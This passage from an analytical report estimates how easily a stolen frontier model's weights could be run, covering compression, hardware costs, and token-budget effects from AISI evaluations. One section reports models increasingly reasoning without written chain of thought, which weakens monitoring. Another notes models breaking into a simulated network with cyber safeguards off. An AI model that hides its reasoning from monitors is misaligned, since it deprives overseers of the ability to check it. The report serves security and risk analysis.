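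DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, whose weights had come out less than a month earlier, so software to run it already existed. A week after R1's release, Unsloth published a 131 GB version that stored most of the experts in under 2 bits per weight and kept more precision elsewhere. Rounding every layer equally had made the model repeat itself endlessly or produce gibberish. Unsloth checked its version mainly by asking it to program a simple video game, which gives little evidence of how the compression affects harder work.

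### Kimi K3's first days

| Machine | Date | Bits per weight | Experts kept | Tokens per second | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | July 28, 2026 | 4.5 (original) | All | 5.8 | Nothing |
| 8 B200s | July 28 | 2.7 | All | 17.5–17.8 | Not measured |
| 4 B200s | by July 31 | 1.7 | All | 36 | 21% of most likely next tokens changed |
| One Mac Studio | by July 31 | about 4 | 20% | 0.16 | Repetition, answers off the subject |
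| One Mac Studio | undated | 1.7 | 71% | 3.0 | Not fully tested |
| Four Mac Studios | undated | 2.3 | All | 14.7 | Not measured |

K3's weights came out on July 27, 2026. vLLM's stated minimum was eight B300s or 16 B200s, and Google Cloud recommended racks of GB200s or GB300s. Neither included H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. A day after the release, a cloud company had K3 running on 32 H100s, according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026).

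SGLang's developers had already written a recipe for four H100 servers, which made Hyperstack's task easier. The SGLang walkthrough of Moonshot AI's model still lists that recipe as awaiting final verification, so Hyperstack was testing published instructions on real machines. Hyperstack says it would take about 52 minutes to go from renting the servers to a working model, including 32 minutes to download the weights.

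With tensor parallelism, 32 is also the only number of H100s that works. The number of chips has to divide both K3's 96 attention heads and its vectors of 7,168 numbers, and 32 is the largest that does. The next largest, 16, would have too little memory.

Hyperstack's setup gave a single user only 5.8 tokens per second, about a twentieth of what vLLM measured on eight GB300s, and four users together got 14. Each token for the single user took 172 ms, although these H100s could read the weights it needs in a few milliseconds. Most of the remaining time was probably spent waiting for the four servers to exchange results over ordinary Ethernet. Hyperstack also ran without speculative decoding.

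The H100s ran K3's original weights with no loss of precision, but could not have processed the longest texts that K3 accepts. The server reported K3's full context window of 1,048,576 tokens, but its cache had room for only 140,352. Even if all the memory left free on each chip had gone to the cache, it would have held only about half the full window.

On the same day, a user reported running a compressed K3 on one server with eight B200s. The files came from a volunteer called GrEarl, who didn't own a machine large enough to load them. GrEarl's first upload could not have worked, because many of its internal names were too long for llama.cpp and it lacked basic information about the model. The corrected files loaded, and the model wrote coherent answers and found a planted fact in a 26,000-token text.

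Unsloth's 594 GB version followed on July 29, according to King of Computer Media's *Open-Source Startup Runs 2.8-Trillion-Parameter Kimi K3 Locally on a Mac Studio* (2026). Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6* reports 36 tokens per second on four B200s. The article says this version keeps 78.9 percent of K3's accuracy, but in Unsloth's guide to Moonshot AI's K3, that figure is how often the version agrees with the original on the most likely next token. It can't be converted into a share of K3's ability.

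### Why so many of these runs use Mac Studios

The Mac Studio is a desktop computer whose processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory. The largest version has 512 GB, as much as 16 RTX 5090 gaming cards. Its memory is slower than theirs, but the amount makes it well suited to mixture-of-experts models.

Moonshot released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. Within about a day, Awni Hannun, a developer of Apple's machine-learning software MLX, reported running it on two Mac Studios at about 15 tokens per second. He didn't have to compress the model because Moonshot had trained it to run at 4-bit precision.

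Six weeks after Hannun's first report, two Macs ran K2 Thinking about 44 percent faster, mostly because the software had improved. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested a set of Macs lent by Apple, using a new feature that lets the machines read each other's memory directly over Thunderbolt cables. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* gives his results for the model as 21.6 tokens per second on two machines and 28.3 on four. A later guide for a sister model, *MLX g32 bf16 conversion for TP=2 Mac Studios @20.1 tok/s average*, reports a similar speed, again without further compression.

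Kimi K3 is too large for two Mac Studios at its original precision. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes a test by Alex Ziskind, who makes videos about AI hardware. He connected four Mac Studios with six Thunderbolt cables and ran an 817 GB version of the model that kept all the experts. The cluster processed 238 prompt tokens per second and generated 14.7 tokens per second.

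At those speeds, the typical 65-turn coding session described earlier would take a little over an hour if the system reused as much earlier text as possible. Ziskind's own test, building a web application, took about four hours. A cloud service using other models finished the same job in about 15 minutes.

Results from single machines suggest that early speeds depend heavily on software. The company Pipe Network removed 80 percent of K3's experts to fit the model on one 512 GB Mac Studio, where it generated one token every six seconds. *Kimi K3 REAP640 IQ1 S GGUF* kept 640 of the 896 experts, at much lower precision, and ran about 19 times as fast on the same kind of machine. Both versions fit in memory, so software probably slowed the first one.

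Laptops can run models of this size only by reading experts from disk. Willison (2026) noted a report on March 24 of Kimi K2.5 running on a 96 GB MacBook Pro, about eight weeks after the model's release. The K3 laptop run that WASTE's developers described on Hugging Face used the same approach.

The delays have stayed short, but the machines have become more expensive. In 2023, a good laptop could run the largest LLaMA model. The four Macs in Ziskind's K3 test cost about $16,000 each, or $64,000 in total. The quickest runs of K3 on its original weights used data-centre chips that few hobbyists could afford.

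### What made each case quick

| Model | Was the design public? | Did the developer help? | Did volunteers help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Yes, in a paper and code | Only through what it had published | Yes |
| Miqu | Mostly, through Llama 2 | No | Few were needed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | Yes, with an 8-bit version | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, through DeepSeek-V3 | Yes, with papers and code | Yes |
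| Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes, through Kimi K2 | Yes, by training for 4 bits | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Yes, and partners saw it early | Extensively | Yes |
| A secretly stolen model | Perhaps not | No | No |

The one-day figure for K3 leaves out much of the preparation. Moonshot had publicly promised to release the weights by July 27, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reported. vLLM had also supported Kimi K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 and Kimi Linear from the day each was released, and Kimi Linear uses the same kind of linear attention as K3. LMSYS built SGLang's support for K3 with Moonshot and Nvidia.

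Umans ran Kimi K3 without private help, but its account, *Kimi K3 from day zero*, credits the SGLang and vLLM teams with supporting the model on the day of release. A thief with an unfamiliar closed model would have to build that support themselves.

### Which of these advantages would a secret thief lack?

The leaked LLaMA and Miqu models both ran on small machines within a week, without direct help from their developers. Such help therefore isn't necessary when a model's design is public. We can't infer from these leaks how long a thief would need if the design were secret, because LLaMA came with a published paper and Miqu was close enough to Llama 2 to run in existing software. Both models were also small by today's standards and used all their weights for every token, so nobody had to spread hundreds of experts across several servers.

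The model's design is the most important thing a thief working in secret might lack. A thief who had also copied the developer's code would be in much the same position as the people who downloaded LLaMA.

A thief working in secret would also lose the kind of volunteer help that K3 received. GrEarl's files depended on one programmer's support for K3 in llama.cpp and another's version of the input format. A third person caught an error in that format, and a fourth, who had a server large enough to test the result, found that answers could come back empty and wrote a fix. For data-centre hardware, an independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, sped up part of K3's prompt processing on H100s, and the vLLM project adapted the improvement for newer chips within a day.

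Compressing a model takes far less effort than testing the result. GrEarl rounded K3's experts to about 2.6 bits in 38.5 minutes on rented GPUs, for under $8. Testing has to establish whether the files load, whether the answers are complete and how much ability the model has lost. A government can assign staff and large servers to this work, and a smaller group can use coding agents for some of it. Both can also download the public tools that volunteers have built since 2023, such as llama.cpp, which Gerganov had to write before LLaMA could run on a laptop.

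A thief could regain the volunteers' help by posting the weights online, as happened with LLaMA and Miqu. But then everyone else would have the model too, and the developer would know about the theft. A spy agency or a company would have strong reasons to keep the weights private and accept slower progress.

### The same weights on smaller machines, or new small models

Better compression and software let the same weights run on smaller or cheaper machines. Separately, developers train new small models that match the large ones of a year or so earlier. People often treat these two trends as one, and both can lead to headlines about frontier AI on a home computer.

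Alongside the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek released much smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers, including one with about 33 billion parameters. Many people who said they were running R1 on a gaming computer were running one of these smaller models. Compressing R1 would not have produced their weights.

Epoch AI estimates that a top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, can run new small models that match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. This is the best-known estimate of how fast frontier ability reaches home computers. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for open-weight models of any size, was a lag of 5 to 22 months.

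The lags in these examples, calculated from Epoch AI's data, are the times between a closed frontier model reaching a score and a small open model reaching a similar one. The small models in the data have at most about 33 billion parameters, which at 4 bits each take up roughly half of an RTX 5090's 32 GB. Epoch AI measures performance with GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning), the Intelligence Index, and LMArena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

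| Measure | Closed model | First small model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024: 54 | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024: 56 | 5 months |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o, May 2024: 74 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, January 2025: 74 | 8 months |
| Intelligence Index | o1, December 2024: 52 | Qwen3-30B, July 2025: 53 | 8 months |
| LMArena | GPT-4o, May 2024: 1,343 | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025: 1,363 | 10 months |

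Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Its measures are also mostly separate questions and short conversations, which are weaker evidence of whether a small model can complete a long job as an agent. The data end in August 2025, before any of the Kimi models in the tables above came out, so the estimate may not hold for late 2026.

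This progress does not improve a model that has already been stolen. Mistral 7B scored 18 on GPQA Diamond in October 2023, and the Qwen3-30B model of July 2025 scored 71, but a copy of Mistral 7B kept since 2023 would still score 18. A thief can download the newer model, but the theft gives them no advantage over anyone else who does.

For the same weights, speed has more room to improve than memory use. Between July and October 2026, Nvidia engineers more than doubled K3's fastest single-user speed on the same number of chips. To save memory, volunteers compressed LLaMA from 16 bits per weight to 4, and DeepSeek-R1 from 8 to about 1.6, but K3 starts at 4.5, which leaves much less to remove. Someone with a similar stolen file will have to wait for machines with more memory or buy them now.

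## How much of a reasoning model's ability depends on the tokens it may spend?

Many of the smaller machines that have run K3 generate fewer than 15 tokens per second. That would be only a nuisance if the model answered immediately, but current models often generate thousands of tokens of reasoning first, and an agent may read and write millions before it finishes a job. A thief who can't process that many tokens gets less ability from the same weights. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from this point when he argues that stealing a model now benefits a thief less than it once did.

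Reasoning models perform worse when they may spend fewer tokens, and the size of the drop depends mainly on the length of the task. On most tests that researchers have run at several token budgets, models keep 70 to 80 percent of their performance with a tenth of the tokens or fewer. They lose more on jobs that would take a skilled person many hours.

### Four ways to spend tokens

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a task. Developers had improved models mostly by using more compute in training, but test-time compute became another major way to improve them with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and o3, announced that December. OpenAI had trained both to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. According to Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), it was in mid-2023 that OpenAI's researchers saw the first results that convinced them this training would scale.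 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the change as moving some computation from training to the time of use, and cites evidence that a smaller model that uses its test-time compute well can beat a larger one on difficult reasoning tasks.

There are four main ways to spend the tokens:

- Longer reasoning. The model writes more before it commits to an answer.
- More tool steps. The model runs a program or a search, reads the result and decides what to do next.
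- Repeated attempts. The model submits an answer, then revises it or tries another approach in the same session.
- Parallel samples. The operator starts several independent sessions on the same task and selects one of the results.

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 10 percent chance of being right, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one right answer. The operator benefits only if they can tell which answer is right.

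The first three methods need tokens in sequence, while parallel samples can share each read of the weights. On eight B300s, the combined speed ceiling for eight requests is 3.6 times the ceiling for one. The gain is smaller with offloading. On Wang and colleagues' server, six requests together ran only 1.6 times as fast as one.

### The UK study of token budgets

The most useful measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per run.

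| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Models | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Complete jobs through a command line | 86 | 6 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Change real software projects | 100 | 6 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level maths problems | 12 | 6 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions without multiple choice | 100 | 6 | 5 million |
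| HealthBench Hard | Reply in difficult medical conversations | 100 | 6 | 10 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Find a hidden code in a short hacking exercise | 71 | 10 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 5 | 100 million |

The six models in the first five tests were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. For the two cyber tests, McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier AISI results, which included Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026.

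In the five main tests, each model ran every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the software showed the model after each submission whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other half, the software only confirmed that it had saved the answer. When a session passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. A separate model ended a run if it judged three or more consecutive submissions equivalent.

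The budgets include the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. In the typical coding session SemiAnalysis recorded, the model read 9.2 million tokens and wrote about 29,000. Most of that input was earlier text, which a server can take from its cache. A budget of 10 million tokens can therefore require far less computation from a thief's machine than a reader might expect, although a model that reasons at length on every turn writes much more.

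### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues compared their largest budgets with the ones that evaluators usually allow. For the two software tests, where evaluators limit time or turns instead of tokens, they estimated the equivalent. The last column of the table divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets:

gain per tenfold increase = gain / log₁₀(largest budget / usual budget)

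| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

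Each tenfold increase in tokens raises TerminalBench scores nearly as much as FrontierMath scores. The total gain on TerminalBench looks small only because its usual budget is already close to the largest one tested. HealthBench is the clearest case where extra tokens don't help, since a 625-fold increase barely changed scores. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from 12 problems and the gains varied between models by almost as much as the average gain.

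On the short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and on TerminalBench, all six were still improving at 10 million. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The two that had levelled off were the oldest model, which seemed unable to get further, and Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, mentions a model that used even more, up to a billion tokens, to rebuild existing software from scratch, work that would take an engineer weeks.

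### What remains with a tenth of the tokens

The same results indicate how much performance a thief would lose with a smaller token budget. Subtracting the average gains from the scores at the largest budgets gives 51 percent on FrontierMath with a million tokens, compared with 62.5 percent with ten million. On Humanity's Last Exam, it gives 30 percent with 64,000 tokens, compared with 42 percent with five million.

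For software, AISI reports that raising the token budget from one million to ten million improved performance by about 25 percent. This must be a relative increase, because AISI gives a similar figure, 22 percent, for the maths and academic tests, where the gains in points were only about half that number. With one million tokens, the models would therefore achieve about 80 percent of what they achieved with ten million.

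| Test | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 81% |
| TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro | 1 million | 10 million | about 80% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 72% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | nearly all |

These low-budget scores come from runs in which the model had plenty of tokens left. The researchers noted how many tokens it had used when it first got the answer right. A model that knew its budget was small might use its tokens more carefully and do slightly better.

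The curves can also be used to estimate how much a model's score falls when compression makes it write more. Qwen3-30B's reasoning grew 19 to 60 percent longer with the better 3-bit methods. At 11.7 points per tenfold increase in tokens, needing 60 percent more tokens for the same work would lower a model's FrontierMath score by 11.7 × log₁₀(1.6), or 2.4 points, with the same token budget. The loss of accuracy from the rounding itself is likely to matter more.

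### Long jobs suffer most

A smaller token budget usually rules out the longest tasks first, which average scores don't show. For 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI compared the time a person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve the task. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work, though tasks vary a lot around this trend.

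Only about 8 percent of the tasks in AISI's hacking exercises needed 10 million tokens or more, so a thief limited to 10 million, a fifth of the full budget of 50 million, could still solve most of what the models solved. The length of task that a model can handle falls much faster as the budget shrinks. AISI measures this with the 80 percent time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, it was roughly 14 hours with 50 million tokens and 2 hours with 2.5 million.

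A power law through those two points gives

time horizon ≈ 14 hours × (token budget / 50 million)^0.65

The horizon would be about three hours with 5 million tokens, a tenth of the budget, and around 40 minutes with 500,000, though the second figure is outside the range AISI measured. The formula is only a rough guide, but another model that AISI tested fits it fairly well. That model's horizon fell from about four hours to 40 minutes over the same range.

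A single long job can also fail completely if it has too few tokens. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A thief with 3 million could get through some early steps, but an attack that stops before it reaches the database has little value. Splitting the job into many short sessions helps only if someone saves the progress of each and passes it to the next.

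### What newer models do with the same budget

A newer model could need fewer tokens for the same tasks, which would help a thief with little hardware. It could also solve harder tasks, or succeed more often on tasks that older models solved only occasionally. McFadyen and colleagues estimated each effect separately. The table gives the fitted difference between the oldest and newest models for tasks of average difficulty. A task counts as within reach if the model solved it in at least two runs.

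| Benchmark | Tasks within reach | Success rate on those tasks | Tokens written per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

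Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, succeeded more reliably on five, and wrote significantly fewer tokens per solution on four. The token comparison is slightly unfair to the newer models, because some of the tasks that only they solved are harder and take more tokens. The pattern was similar when McFadyen and colleagues included only tasks that every model could solve, with the newest models using about 60 percent fewer tokens than the oldest on the hacking exercises and 39 percent fewer on TerminalBench. But AISI found that newer models did worse than older ones on 10 to 30 percent of tasks.

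Models' capabilities can increase abruptly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two models in the title, which OpenAI released in autumn 2026, broke into the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored two points above K3 on the Intelligence Index in July, never succeeded.

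Stealing a newer model benefits a thief even with a small token budget, but the benefit is greater with a large one. In tests with the security company Irregular in March 2026, AISI found that newer models kept improving at token budgets where older ones had largely stopped. Later, it found that time horizons on hacking tasks were growing about 60 percent faster when it measured them with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

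### Where extra tokens stop paying

Past a certain length, more reasoning can make an answer worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter models on 60 competition maths problems, allowing 500 to 16,000 tokens per problem. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the 12,000-token peak probably doesn't apply to K3. McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call because other researchers had found that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaks at around that length. They split their largest token budgets across many calls.

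Agents that can use tools keep improving for much longer, but more slowly. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated the results on chess's Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

Independent sampling provides a natural baseline. If one operator draws ten times as many samples as another, the odds are ten to one that the best sample is theirs, so every tenfold increase in samples adds exactly 400 points on the Elo scale. Several of the agents gained more than this at first, because they could build on their earlier work, but all of them gained less with the largest budgets. At that point, an operator who could recognise the best result would do better to start new sessions than to extend the same one.

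For the hardest problems, most of the spending produces no solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures in mathematics, giving each model one attempt per conjecture and up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two, one with a proof and one with a counterexample. It disproved a third but exceeded the limit by spending $405. The other four models settled none. A thief with a small machine would settle few of these conjectures, as would a well-funded user.

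### Effort settings and their prices

Companies let customers choose how much effort a model puts into a task. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) recorded how this choice affects cost when agents carry out physics research from start to finish. All figures in the table are averages per task except the median cost. Sol, Terra and Luna are versions of GPT-5.6.

| Model | Effort | Average cost | Median cost | Tool calls | Hours |
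|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | $26.91 | $15.24 | 194 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | $19.21 | $11.60 | 78 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Max | $10.35 | $6.93 | 117 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | $2.79 | $1.77 | 44 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Max | $5.80 | $3.73 | 139 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Extra high | $2.22 | $1.53 | 48 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Max | $0.68 | $0.42 | 150 | 1.0 |
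| GPT-5.6 Luna | Extra high | $0.41 | $0.24 | 98 | 0.8 |

Dropping one effort level cut costs by 29 percent with Astra and 73 percent with Sol. The choice of model affected cost more than the effort level did, with a 40-fold gap between Astra and Luna at maximum effort. Costs also varied widely between tasks. At maximum effort, the most expensive 5 percent of Astra's tasks each cost at least $90.77, about six times the median, so a thief who budgeted for a typical task would run short on some tasks.

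These are customer prices, which include the company's profit and reflect the savings from large batches, so they are better for comparing settings than for estimating what a thief would spend.

A better model can also finish sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. Both times are simulated.

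The software around the model, called the harness, can matter more than effort. It gives the model its tools and controls what information it receives at each step. EconoTimes (2026) describes an extreme case on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 percent at maximum effort in the benchmark's standard harness, and 99.9 percent in a setup with an adapter for OpenAI's models. A thief who copied the weights but not a suitable harness could lose more ability than one who had both but cut the token budget tenfold.

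### Hard calculations for under $3

Some very difficult problems need few tokens. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from researchers in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. One problem was to calculate in four dimensions a quantity that a published paper had calculated in five, for black strings, a relative of black holes. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation correctly.

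GPT-6 Astra solved 98 percent of the problems for an average of under $3 each. At Moonshot's price for K3, $3 buys 200,000 output tokens. Going by AISI's trend for software and cyber tasks, a day of human work would probably take many millions of tokens, though AISI's count includes input tokens.

The explanation is probably knowledge stored in the weights. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 92 percent of the problems even without internet access, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. A model that has memorized a method doesn't have to search for it. Extra tokens therefore can't easily make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights are public, solved 54 percent with internet access and 50 percent without. A thief who deletes experts or heavily rounds their weights may lose this kind of knowledge,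 and the model could then need more tokens on a machine chosen for its low price.

The problems, which Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, had definite answers and known methods. Choosing a question and carrying a project through takes more than solving such problems. Running Astra on the open-ended physics tasks in *FrontierPhysics* cost at least six times as much on average.

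### Reasoning without writing it down

Newer models also do more of their reasoning inside the network, without writing it out. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as a problem for oversight, because it leaves less text for people to check. It would also help a thief with a slow machine, because the model would have fewer tokens to generate.

AISI gave models competition maths problems and allowed no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any earlier model solved would take about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without written working to better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and to some changes in architecture.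 draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that models which predict text better can do more without written reasoning.

Fewer tokens don't always mean proportionally less computation. draganover mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of the same layers several times. If so, each token would take more arithmetic, and a machine serving a single user might have to reread the looped weights from memory on every pass. The model would take up no more memory, but it would generate tokens more slowly.

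Unwritten reasoning also can't replace tool steps. An agent repairing software still has to run the program and read the error message. The savings should therefore be greatest for self-contained questions, which already needed the fewest tokens.

### Does missing feedback waste a thief's tokens?

Letting the model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The gain from the first answer to the last ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Telling the model whether it was right made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. The other three benchmarks showed no significant effect of feedback on eventual success.

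Much of what a thief might want from the model is easy to check. Code passes its tests or fails, and a login works or doesn't. In such cases the thief is no worse off than the developer, although repeated failures against a real target could alert its defenders. But an analyst who asks a question of judgement, such as what a foreign government probably intends, can't check the answer, and further attempts may only produce more plausible text.

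The scoring of the results without feedback is also more generous than real use, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later changed its answer. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores didn't change on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. In a small trial, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some tests.

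How good does the selection have to be? Suppose an operator keeps sampling until a checker accepts an answer. The checker always accepts right answers, but also accepts a fraction f of wrong ones. The chance that the accepted answer is right is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If a single attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time and the checker accepts 10 percent of wrong answers, the accepted answer is right 53 percent of the time. If a single attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, this falls to 9 percent, and using more tokens for further attempts won't raise it. The automatic grader for Humanity's Last Exam accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers, but it could compare them with the official solutions, which a thief wouldn't have for questions nobody has answered.

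Selecting the right answer matters most for parallel samples. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total budget. They counted the ten as a success if any of them solved the task, which assumes that a successful run can always be picked out.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
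| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

On the three tests with tools, splitting the token budget across ten runs helps only when the budget is very large, because each run needs millions of tokens to make progress. The newest models gain least from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

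When a task involves tools, a thief with few tokens would therefore usually do best to spend them on a single run. This also avoids having to choose among the results of several runs, but it gives up the higher throughput a machine gets from handling several requests at once.

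## What does the hardware cost, and who already has it?

Long agent jobs can occupy a machine for days, so a thief has to consider the hardware's price, which is high in late 2026, as well as its speed. The table multiplies the number of chips each machine needs by the rental price per chip for November 28, 2026, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

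| Machine | Version of K3 | Per chip-hour | Whole machine per hour | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | Original | $10.85 | $87 | $62,000 |
| 32 H100s | Original | $2.95 | $94 | $68,000 |
| 16 H200s | Original | $6.88 | $110 | $79,000 |
| 16 B200s | Original | $9.52 | $152 | $110,000 |
| 8 H200s | Compressed to 2.5 bits | $6.88 | $55 | $40,000 |

The B300 costs the most per chip, but B300s are the cheapest option to rent for K3's original weights because eight are enough. The 32 H100s cost only slightly more per hour but are far slower. If eight B300s match the 111 tokens per second that vLLM measured on GB300s, a lone user would pay about $217 per million tokens. On the H100s, at Hyperstack's figure of 5.8 tokens per second, the same user would pay $4,500. Speculative decoding could lower the B300 figure to about $73, which is still almost five times what Moonshot charges.

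Rental prices vary a lot with the seller and the contract. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 per hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In early September, the lowest hourly prices in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* were $3.51 for a B300 and $4.31 for a GB300. GPUTable includes machines that the provider can take back at short notice and machines that require a long commitment, so a thief who needs a node for one week may not get these prices. A full rack of 72 GB300s would cost $310 per hour at the lowest September price, and about $780 if each chip cost as much as a B300 did in late November.

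### Buying instead of renting

Nvidia's partners rarely publish whole-server prices, but these can be estimated from large orders. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that one Singaporean cloud company imported hardware worth $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, between 2023 and November 2025. That is about $34,000 per GPU, or $270,000 for a node of eight. Two orders for the older H100 came to about $25,000 per chip, or $200,000 per node.

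Newer machines probably cost more. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning a GB300 costs a large cloud company $2.31 per hour, probably including running costs, or about $650,000 for eight over four years. Renting eight B300s at the November price would cost $270,000 in a little over four months and $650,000 in about ten. Buying therefore makes sense for a government or company that expects to use the model for a year or more, while a criminal group planning one job would do better to rent.

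| Machine | Approximate cost to buy | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Server with 1.5 TB of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090s | $22,000–50,000 or more for the memory alone | about 2 kW |
| 8 H100s | $200,000 | up to 10 kW |
| 8 B200s or B300s | $270,000–650,000 | 10 kW or more |
| 72 GB300s | $2.4–5.8 million | over 100 kW |

One report suggests that prices are much higher in China. EconoTimes mentions documents in which a single rack of GB300s secured a $14 million loan, or $194,000 per chip. The loan may have had other security too, so this isn't a reliable price.

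The cheapest machine is hard to rent as a unit. Two RTX 5090s cost $0.28 per hour at the lowest price on GPUTable, but the renter also needs a host computer with 1.5 TB of memory. Workstation cards with 96 GB each suit offloading better, because two of them can hold the 114 GB of K3's weights outside the routed experts. A typical price for one such card, the RTX PRO 6000, was $1.46 per hour on November 14, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*.

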